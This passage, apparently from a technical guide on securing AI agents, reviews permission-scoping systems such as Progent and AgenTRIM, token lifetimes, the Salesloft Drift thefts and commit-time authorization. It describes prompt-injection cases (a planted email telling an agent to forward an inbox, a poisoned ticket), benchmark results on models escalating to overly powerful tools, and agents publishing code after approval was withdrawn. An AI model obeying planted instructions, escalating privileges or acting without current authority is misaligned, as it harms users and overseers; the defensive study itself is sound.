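2. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack (a workplace chat service). The policy model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
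3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". The policy model proposes limiting messages to that recipient. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The agent tries to do so, but no rule allows it to send email. Progent refuses the call and returns an error that explains why.
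5. The agent posts the summary to Slack, which the policy allows.

To tell a narrower policy from a wider one, Progent compares the complete sets of calls they allow. If A(P) is the set allowed by the current policy P, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. Progent tests the condition with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Here the solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P denies. The comparison doesn't use a language model, so an attacker who fools the policy model can get it to propose a wider policy but can't apply that policy without approval.

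The weak point is the approval of requests for more access. In step 2, an email led the agent to make such a request, and it was right to approve it. If the planted email in step 4 also misled the policy model, the resulting request should be denied, but it would look much the same to the solver. Progent can deny all expansions, approve them all, apply a separate rule for each tool, or ask a person.

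Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, travel, messaging and banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these runs, every expansion was approved automatically. The results therefore show that the policy model wrote good policies, but they provide little evidence about how much protection the solver's check adds. The first policy, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed the reviewer's approval.

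The incident-response agent would probably ask more often, because it can't know which repair it needs until it has read the logs, whereas in many AgentDojo tasks the request makes the goal clear. With newer models, there are also fewer successful attacks for such a system to prevent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% of the time with Progent.

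Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. If an agent is allowed to buy from any of five suppliers, text planted by an attacker could persuade it to favour one of them.

### Other ways to choose the permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) decides which permissions an agent needs without using a language model. It starts from the OAuth scopes that a service already defines and records which tool calls each scope allows. A scope that allows more tools counts as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope solves an optimisation problem to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. It then asks the user to approve any new scope, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera.

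When Zhu and colleagues asked language models, rather than MiniScope, to choose the smallest set of permissions, commercial models scored 70–83% and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–7% to the running time. But in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

MiniScope also can't set limits finer than the service's own scopes, so it can't restrict who receives an email if one scope covers all sending. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose a set and doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. Suppose the incident-response agent could find a fault in either the application logs or the database's query history. Neither permission includes the other, and which one exposes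 less depends on what customers typed.

Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, adjust access at every step. Before deployment, AgenTRIM examines the agent's code and runs the agent to establish which tools it really has. In 500 test configurations, this inventory missed 0.3% of the tools and invented none. By default, AgenTRIM labels a tool high-risk if it makes lasting changes and low-risk if it only reads. Its rules at run time depend on what the agent proposes to do next:

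- If the agent proposes only low-risk tools, it can use any low-risk tool.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, it gets those tools and no others, and a separate model judges each call.
- If it proposes a mixture, only the low-risk calls can go ahead, and the others have to wait for a later step.

Under the second rule, a hijacked agent gets the dangerous tools it requests unless the judging model blocks them. The judging model receives only a summary of the task's progress, but a model writes that summary partly from tool outputs, so an attacker's text might still influence it. AgenTRIM also made the agent take about 1.85 times as long.

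*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, which sets an agent's policy before the agent starts work. A model writes the policy from the user's request and from information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. The model never sees the body of an email, so text planted there can't change the policy. But this also means the model can't predict what a task such as "do what my manager's email asks" will require.

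An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 12.0 of 20 office tasks with Conseca, 14.0 with no policy and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. When Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to act on urgent emails.

Policies like these are easy to get slightly wrong. One rule in the paper checks that a recipient's address contains "@work.com" but not that the address ends there, so it would also accept bob@work.com.attacker.example.

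A policy fixed in advance suits the example company's cost-reporting agent, which does the same job every week. The incident-response agent needs something closer to Progent, because its task changes as it learns more.

### A test of role limits and task limits

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a design with three layers: a role ceiling, a classifier that predicts the permissions each task needs, and rules against certain combinations. A later study by Noyan tests the design on an invented company with six departments and measures how much access these limits remove.

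A language model generated 600 tasks, each labeled with the permissions it needs out of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The most dangerous permissions count for three points each, the middle group for two and the rest for one, so an agent with all 15 holds 31 points. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

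| Limits applied | Average points removed, out of 31 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

These shares look high partly because the baseline is an agent that holds all 15 permissions for every task. Few companies would give a finance agent that much access. The classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling alone, which is a fairer measure of what task limits add.

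The score also rises when permissions that the task needed are removed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. Noyan's other figures imply that the classifier's correct grants averaged about 4.4 points per task. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have scored at most about 86%.

The classifier withheld something necessary in 21% of tasks, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a version fit for real use must deny something necessary in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks required. No version met both conditions. RoBERTa-large, in its recommended form, reached a precision of 0.915 but denied too much. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan gave six examples, denied something necessary in 11% of tasks, but its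 precision was 0.842.

If the example company's agents ran 40 tasks a day, a 21% rate would interrupt about eight of them, often enough for engineers to start approving requests out of habit.

The right balance depends on the permission. Let p be the probability that a task needs it, H the expected cost of granting it unnecessarily and D the cost of wrongly denying it. Granting is better when:

p × D > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + D)

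Noyan's recommended version requires a classifier confidence of 0.8 for the most dangerous permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the rest. If the confidence is accurate, these cut-offs imply that an unnecessary grant is four times as bad as a wrong denial in the first group and two thirds as bad in the last. A company that loses money every minute its product is down might choose a lower cut-off for some of the incident-response agent's permissions.

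A better classifier may not help much, because some permissions are too coarse. The permission to read databases covers both harmless and sensitive data, and it accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess. Noyan suggests splitting this permission by the sensitivity of the data.

The classifier also relies on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much access if an attacker has poisoned that description. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't measure how often such an attack would work. At the example company, the coding agent takes its tasks from tickets, and a customer could submit one claiming that the bug fix requires reading the database and uploading a file. The classifier should therefore read only text from people authorized to assign the agent work. Even if an attack makes the classifier grant too much access, the role ceiling still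 applies.

### Limits on combinations

Noyan's third layer removes one permission from each risky pair. For example, an agent that can read a database loses permission to make web requests, except in the data department, whose work requires both. These rules removed nothing when applied after the RoBERTa-large classifier, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair.

When Noyan removed the classifier and applied the rules to the role ceilings, the rules cut exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the pair, so it would make more sense to let an agent use either permission and then refuse the other. Noyan recommends this version but hasn't tested it.

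Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers the same three properties as the ceiling that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two in one session, and a person should supervise it if a task needs all three. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three, because it read a stranger's issue, could open private repositories and could publish a pull request. The narrower token would have removed its access to private data. An agent with only two may still do damage, because an attacker may get one that reads strangers' text and can publish to post something harmful, even without any private data.

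The rule is harder to apply to a team of agents. Suppose the log-search agent reads customer records and writes its findings in a ticket. The coding agent reads that ticket and tickets from customers, and can publish to a public repository. Neither agent breaks the rule on its own, but together they give an attacker a route from the records to the public. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across agents at the design stage, so a company can decide where to add approvals or reduce permissions. Surapani and colleagues regard limits on combinations and enforcement at run time as the two main gaps in current systems.

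### Whether agents choose the lesser tool

Even narrow permissions can leave an agent with several ways to do its job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues later reused. In more than 30% of scenarios, six of the eleven models tested used a powerful tool before they had tried every ordinary one: Qwen3-8B (64.9%), Llama-3.1-8B (55.9%), MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so less often, and GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in less than 10% of scenarios.

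Failures of ordinary tools made even careful models more likely to use powerful ones. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it used a powerful tool in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed.

Ordinary safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to carry out legitimate ones cautiously. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

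Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalised early escalation. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B used excessive power fell but was still 27.0%, and the model lost little general ability. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't retrain it this way.

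The privilege labels that Parkinson and colleagues tested in October 2026 are a cheaper remedy. Their five conditions separate the effect of the labels from that of the instruction to prefer the least privilege. Labels alone reduced early escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points. That largest reduction came from Qwen3.5-397B, whose results under all five conditions were:

| Help given | Escalated early | Escalated after trying every ordinary tool | Finished safely | Didn't finish |
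|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |
| Irrelevant labels | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |

Labels alone mostly delayed escalation. The instruction did more to prevent it, probably because it told the model to retry at the same level of privilege. The irrelevant labels, which gave each tool's response time, didn't help, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

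The other models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-v3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Labels reduced early escalation in all of them except Claude, which rarely escalated even without labels. Part of Llama's apparent improvement came from failing to finish scenarios. Its completion rate fell from 82.0% without labels to 45.2% with them, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Neither study shows how models released since then behave.

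The labels don't have to be perfect. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the privilege scores with random numbers, the two Qwen3 models they tested kept most of the benefit. Deliberately false labels are a greater danger. An outsider who writes a tool's description could mark a powerful tool as harmless, so the company should write the labels itself.

### Combining enforcement with the agent's own judgement

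An enforcement point blocks a forbidden call even when an attacker controls the model, which neither training nor instructions can guarantee. Training and instructions are useful for guiding an agent's choices among permitted tools. The example company can therefore label its tools and instruct its agents to retry before escalating, but it shouldn't treat an agent's good behavior as a reason to widen any permissions.

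Enforcement can also make an agent's choices worse. A wrongly denied call may look to the agent like another failed tool, and in ToolPrivBench such failures pushed models toward more powerful tools. A clear refusal might have a different effect from a temporary error, but neither study tested this. To be safe, the company should include in each refusal which permission is missing and how to request it, as Progent's error messages partly do. It should also remove the powerful alternatives from the task so that the agent can't use them to get around a refusal.

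The company has to decide which calls need the strictest limits. AgenTRIM treats reading as low-risk by default, while Noyan puts reading a database in the most dangerous group. Noyan's choice seems better for private data. OpenAI points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but a disclosure can't always be undone. The leak in the GitHub demonstration also depended on permission to read. The agents can have broad access to measurements and test results, but they should need a specific grant to read customer records, send anything outside the company or delete data.

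Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring false denials as well as excess access. The company can measure false denials before it enforces a new limit by logging the calls that the limit would have refused and letting them through. After a few weeks, an engineer can compare those calls with the finished tasks to see which calls the agents needed. The agents keep their old permissions during the trial, so the company should keep the trial short and continue to block the most dangerous actions.

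## Short-lived tokens from issue to revocation

The example company gives its agents tokens that last minutes or hours instead of permanent keys, so a thief can use a stolen token only until it expires. Narrow permissions limit what the thief can do in that time.

### One token from start to finish

At 14:00 the deployment agent has a change to the orders service to release. Its token goes through four stages:

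1. The agent's launcher proves its workload identity by sending AWS a signed statement from an identity provider that the company trusts. It requests the deployment role for 15 minutes, with a session policy for the orders service.
2. AWS's token service checks the signature and the role's trust policy. It returns a key ID, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time of 14:15.
3. The agent's tools sign each request with the secret key. AWS checks the signature and the expiry time, then calculates the agent's effective permissions again for that request.
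4. The release finishes at 14:06, and the tools discard the credentials. Any copy that ended up in a log works until 14:15, when AWS starts refusing it. If the release had run late, the launcher would have requested a new set before then.

The company can choose 15 minutes because AWS lets the caller set a role session's length, up to the role's maximum. An administrator can set that maximum from 1 to 12 hours, according to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, but a session that starts from another role's session can last at most an hour. Google Cloud also lets the caller request a lifetime, according to *Method*, its reference page for issuing service-account tokens. GitHub lists fixed lifetimes for the tokens of a GitHub App, which is an identity for a program that works with repositories. The app uses an installation token when it acts as itself and a user token when it acts for a person.

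| Token | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1–12 hours, set for each role |
| Google Cloud service-account token | None stated | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 12 under an organisation policy |
| GitHub App installation token | No setting | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GitHub App user token | No setting | 8 hours | No limit if the app doesn't use expiry |

AWS's documentation also mentions sessions of 12 and 36 hours, but those figures apply to temporary credentials for permanent user accounts, not to roles.

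An agent's token may not have the lifetime that an administrator configured. Many companies obtain cloud tokens through Vault, HashiCorp's secrets manager. HashiCorp's *Vault GCP secrets Access Tokens 60 minute TTL* explains that Vault doesn't apply its own lifetime setting to Google access tokens, which last 60 minutes. A company should check the expiry time on a real token before relying on the setting.

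A service can record every token it issues and look each one up when a request arrives. It can instead write the details into the token and sign them, so its servers can check the token without a lookup. GitHub began moving installation tokens to a signed format in April 2026 to issue them faster under heavy load, and the tokens grew from 40 characters to about 520. GitHub (2026) warns that programs may fail if they expect the old length or pattern. A scanner that searches logs for leaked tokens by the old pattern could miss the new ones. Signed tokens are also harder to cancel, because cancelling one doesn't change its text. The service still needs some record of cancelled tokens to refuse one before it expires.

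### What a shorter lifetime is worth

If a theft is equally likely at every moment of a token's life, the thief has on average half of that life left:

average exposure = lifetime / 2

That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a key that the company replaces every 90 days. By this measure, the key exposes the company for 2,160 times as long.

Averages matter less when an attack takes only seconds. Suppose the thief acts at once and needs a time h to do the damage, and the token lasts for a time L. The share of thefts that leave enough time is:

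1 − h/L

The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A one-hour token would still have at least nine seconds left in 99.75% of thefts, and a 15-minute token would in 99%, so shortening the lifetime does almost nothing to stop a thief who already knows which command to send.

The simple average understates the benefit in another common case, when credentials leak into logs and chat histories, where a thief may find them a week later. By then a one-hour token has expired, but a 90-day key probably still works.

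Refresh tokens can cancel out much of the benefit of short-lived tokens. A GitHub App's user token expires after eight hours, but the refresh token that renews it lasts six months. Each refresh token works once, and GitHub then issues a new user token and refresh token and disables the old pair. A thief who uses a stolen refresh token before the app does can therefore keep renewing access, while the app's next renewal fails. The company should treat such a failure as a possible theft and not just ask the user to log in again.

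Someone who controls the machine where an agent runs may not need to steal a token at all, because the token service will keep issuing new ones to what looks like the right software. The exposure is then:

time until someone removes the intruder + time left on the last token copied

If the intruder stays for ten days, cutting the lifetime from an hour to 15 minutes saves the company at most 45 minutes.

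### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites and could connect it to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from Drift's customers.

Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment. Mandiant's closing summary adds that the attacker used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and copied some of them from environment variables.

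Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reconstructed its own case from logs:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in with Drift's credential and lists the kinds of record |
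| 14 August | The attacker counts accounts and users and looks up the limits on requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | The attacker counts the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | The attacker starts a bulk export of the cases |
| 17 August, 11:15:18 | The export ends |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | The attacker deletes the export job to hide it |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's connections to Salesforce |
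| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |

The export took 202 seconds. A one-hour token would have left enough time for it in 94% of thefts, and a 15-minute token in 78%. The preparation took more than four days, so short-lived tokens would have interrupted the attacker many times unless the attacker could renew them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens.

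Customers sometimes paste keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attacker was mainly after credentials, and saw searches of the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The incident reports don't give the tokens' ages, although Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes them as forgotten credentials, many of them months old. Cloudflare was still using Drift to talk to visitors, so a search for unused tokens would have left its connection in place. Tighter permissions would have helped more, since a website chatbot rarely needs to export every support case.

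The clean-up also depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could replace the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens for everyone. Customers who had connected other products with API keys had to revoke each key themselves in those products.

### Tokens that work only for one holder

Drift's tokens worked from the attacker's own servers. A sender-constrained token avoids this because it works only for the holder of a particular cryptographic key. NIST names DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, as a defence against many kinds of token theft. It extends OAuth and works like this:

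1. The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. It signs its request for a token with the private key.
2. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For every request, the software signs a new proof that covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a number it uses once and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof is recent, matches this request and comes from the key named in the token.

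For a restart of the orders replica, the important contents might be:

```
Token   "cnf": {"jkt": "fingerprint of the agent's public key"}

Proof   "htm": "POST"                                     type of request
        "htu": "https://orders.company.example/restart"   web address
        "iat": 1796133720                                 14:02 UTC
        "jti": "b81f-22c7"                                number used once
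        "ath": "fingerprint of the token"
```

A thief who copies only the token can't sign a proof. If the thief also copies the proof, they can at most repeat the same request for a short time, and a service that stores recent numbers will reject the repeat.

Mutual TLS does the same through the encrypted connection. The agent and the service each present a certificate when they connect, and the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's certificate. This suits a company that already issues certificates to its agents through SPIRE. But many companies end the encrypted connection at a load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, and the load balancer must then reliably pass on the certificate details. DPoP avoids that problem but requires an extra signature for each request.

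AWS's signed requests give some of this protection, because the secret key is never sent with the request. However, the agent's tools hold the secret key and the session token together, and anyone who copies both can use them elsewhere. DPoP has the same weakness if the software stores its private key in a file beside the token. Keeping the key in a hardware chip that can't export it prevents copying, but an intruder on the machine can still use the chip to create signatures.

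None of these methods stops prompt injection, because the hijacked agent is the token's rightful holder and its software signs the attacker's request like any other. DPoP's proof also doesn't cover the request body. If the body specifies which replica to restart, a compromised program between the agent and the service could substitute another replica without invalidating the proof.

Accepting a token only from approved network addresses is a cruder way to tie it to its user. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic came from, and the attacker connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from other addresses. Restricting that account to the published addresses would have blocked those logins, although an attacker inside Drift's systems could have bypassed the restriction.

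### Expiry compared with revocation

Expiry needs no action from anyone. Revocation can end access sooner, but somebody first has to notice a problem. A thief's access to a particular token ends after whichever is shorter:

time left on the token, or time to notice + time for the revocation to take effect

Twelve days passed between the first known Drift thefts and the mass revocation. A revocation that late makes no difference for a one-hour access token, but it matters for refresh tokens and permanent keys, which would otherwise have kept working.

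AWS's pages seem to disagree about whether revocation is possible. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke credentials after AWS issues them, while AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains how to do it. The two fit together because AWS leaves the credential valid but checks its permissions on every request. An administrator can therefore make it useless by denying it everything. This policy statement, attached to a role, refuses all of the role's sessions that began before 14:07:

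```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T14:07:00Z"}
  }
}
```

The change may take a few minutes to reach all of AWS, which is a large part of a 15-minute token's life. It also doesn't stop a thief who can assume the role again at 14:08, so the company has to block that access first. Legitimate users also need new sessions. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes that the AWS command-line tool stores credentials until they expire, so an engineer's commands may keep failing until she clears the stored copy.

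The administrator can also stop one agent without disturbing others that use the role. Denying the source identity "incident-response" stops every copy of that agent. Denying the session name "ir-7f3c" stops a single copy, unless it moves to another role under a new session name. An explicit denial is safer than removing permissions from the role, because a bucket's own policy may still grant the agent access.

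Changes to a person's account take effect more slowly than changes to a policy, because AWS keeps their role credentials valid for the whole session. An engineer who starts a 12-hour session at 9 a.m. and loses her job at 10 a.m. could keep working in production until 9 p.m., unless an administrator also blocks the session. Some applications connected to AWS's sign-on service check more often, about every 60 minutes according to AWS.

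Continuous access evaluation is meant to close this gap. The identity provider notifies services when it disables an account or detects a risk, and the services reject that account's existing tokens. Access can then end within minutes even if a token has hours left. This works only with services that process these notifications, and a lost or late notification leaves the token usable. The company shouldn't extend token lifetimes until it has tested every service that accepts the tokens.

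Google's user tokens typically stop working within a few seconds of revocation, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). These tokens always identify a person, so this figure doesn't apply to the service accounts that many agents use.

GitHub offers large customers emergency controls that can block or delete many credentials at once, but these don't affect App installation tokens, deploy keys or the tokens of automated workflows, which agents often use. The company would have to uninstall the app to disable its installation tokens, and delete each deploy key separately. A workflow token can't be revoked manually and works until its job ends. Revoking a credential can also leave other credentials created with it active. For example, if an organisation's owner revokes a member's fine-grained token, any SSH keys (login keys for reaching repositories) created with that token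 still work.

The company should therefore write and rehearse a procedure for stopping each agent that covers every credential the agent holds, including SSH keys as well as tokens.

### Jobs that outlast their token

Some work takes longer than an hour. If the incident-response agent is copying ten tables to a repaired database and its token expires after the sixth table, the database may end up with a mix of old and new data.

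A longer-lived token is the simplest remedy, where the provider allows one. But an AWS session that starts from another role's session can't exceed an hour, and a thief can use a stolen 12-hour token for six hours on average. Renewing the token is usually better. Many tools get new cloud credentials automatically, but a program that creates a token directly may have to replace it. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* states that such credentials don't refresh automatically.

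Automatic renewal brings its own danger, because an agent that can renew forever has a standing privilege in practice. The launcher should check before each renewal that the task is still open and that nobody has cancelled it, and it should refuse after a fixed deadline. For the table copy, the company might allow 30-minute tokens for up to four hours:

most renewals = 4 hours / 30 minutes − 1 = 7

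The launcher should renew the token a few minutes before it expires, in case the token service is slow to respond. The agent should record each table it finishes, so that a new session can continue from there. Before starting a step that can't stop halfway, the agent should check that enough time remains to finish it.

When an agent asks AWS to restore a database from a backup, AWS completes the restoration even if the agent disconnects or its token expires. This is convenient, but it also means that revoking the token may not stop tasks the agent has already started.

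### Keeping credentials away from the model

When an engineer pastes a key into a prompt, the key may end up in the conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory and any code the agent writes. Text planted by an attacker could later cause the agent to reveal it. Agents may also find credentials that nobody gave them, as the agent at PocketOS did.

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without seeing it. The agent's code sends a request with no credential in it. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks that the company has approved the destination host for that agent, adds the right key from a vault, and returns only the response to the agent.

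*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system on 27 September 2026. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes the vault they tested. They ran code in the product's sandbox as an agent would, with one connection to GitHub and, separately, one to FRED, a service for economic data. For each of 16 probes, they decided in advance which result would count as secure.

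All 16 gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code contained no credential. The researchers found no secret in 20 environment variables or 12 common file locations. Three outside services that send back whatever they receive returned no key, and OpenAI's service rejected a request because it lacked one. The sandbox also couldn't reach the addresses where cloud machines normally fetch credentials for their roles.

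The FRED connection never worked, however. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was set up to put it in a request header. Kenney and colleagues count this as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since no key leaked. The failure also weakens the other results a little. They searched the files and tried the cloud addresses only during the FRED experiment, so they never made those checks alongside a credential they had shown to work.

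Sixteen probes of one product can reveal an obvious leak, but they can't show how well the vault would resist a determined attacker. The team didn't test redirects to other sites, domain name tricks or a compromised destination, and didn't use a model under attack. An independent test with hijacked agents would be more informative.

Even a perfect vault leaves the key's permissions unchanged. If the GitHub key can delete repositories, a hijacked agent can ask the proxy to delete one without ever seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats, each out of 25. They estimated that the vault lowered the score for a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connection only from 20 to 15.

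A vault also keeps many keys in one place, as Drift's AWS environment did. The company can reduce the resulting risk by having the proxy obtain short-lived tokens from services that offer them, and by storing permanent keys only for the rest.

### Checking authority when an action takes effect

A token's expiry prevents new requests but doesn't undo old ones. Suppose an engineer approves a production release at 14:00, the agent reads the approval, and the engineer withdraws it at 14:05. The token is still valid, and neither the code nor the target has changed, so the release goes through at 14:06. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to prevent this. Under this rule, the service that makes a lasting change must confirm, in the same indivisible step as the change, that at least one approval meets all of these conditions:

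- It is still in force and covers this exact action.
- The facts it relied on, such as the version of a file, haven't changed.
- Any earlier steps it depends on have finished.
- The request matches it in target, operation and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the line of work that led to the request.

A single approval must meet every condition on the list. For example, an engineer might give approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a colleague gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. A service that checks each condition separately could see that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 is for the current version, and accept the change even though no live approval covers version 8.

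Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the user hadn't approved, such as running a command with arguments that it hadn't displayed. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. In OpenClaw, for instance, a user's approval to run a script still counted after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common the problem is in other products.

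Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. Five models worked on 18 invented tasks under instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During a task, an approval or one of the facts behind it changed. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often it finished the task without authority when the service didn't enforce the rule:

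| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety system refused some of the requests. The first column overstates the models' carelessness, because in many runs they could not have discovered the change. But in 14 of GPT's 36 runs, its ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and GPT still finished without authority in 8 of those 14. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only when the agent used it, and only GPT used it consistently.

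A notice can't help if approval is withdrawn after the agent last checks for it, so the service has to check too. In a separate test, agents fixed bugs and published the code. When the publishing service checked only that the code was the expected version, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs in which their approval had been withdrawn. All of that code passed its tests, so a measure of task success would have missed the problem. When the service also checked that the approval was still valid, none of the 12 revoked releases reached production. In 11 of those runs, the agent instead published to a staging area, which its instructions named as an approved alternative.

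The check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the data. Even if the database checks with the approval service just before it acts, somebody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use pass for one exact action. The database uses up the pass in the same step as the change. If somebody withdraws the approval after the pass is issued but before it expires, the change may still go through.

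A token can also expire before a worker uses it. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none used a token within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, about 96% did. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took around 50 milliseconds.

A queue adds time between approving an action and carrying it out, and the agent's authority can change in that time. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is still in a queue when the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence about the agent. Each order carries the version number of the authority that allowed it, so the worker that submits orders can see that this one was approved under version 41, while the current version is 42, and reject it. Shajari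 has tested the design only with a simulated broker.

The example company can't build such a step into AWS. AWS rechecks the role's permissions on every request, but not whether an engineer has withdrawn approval for a release. The company's gateway can read the approval immediately before it contacts AWS, which shortens the gap to a fraction of a second but doesn't close it. For changes to its own databases, the company can store the approval beside the data and check both in one transaction. That extra work makes most sense for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending them outside the company.

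## Just-in-time access and zero standing privilege

The deployment agent's token lasts 15 minutes, but its launcher can request another at any hour, so the underlying permission never expires. With just-in-time access, the company grants the permission itself on request for a limited period, then withdraws it automatically. NIST observes that the practice is still far from universal, even though zero-trust designs, which recheck access continually, are spreading.

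### Being eligible for a permission

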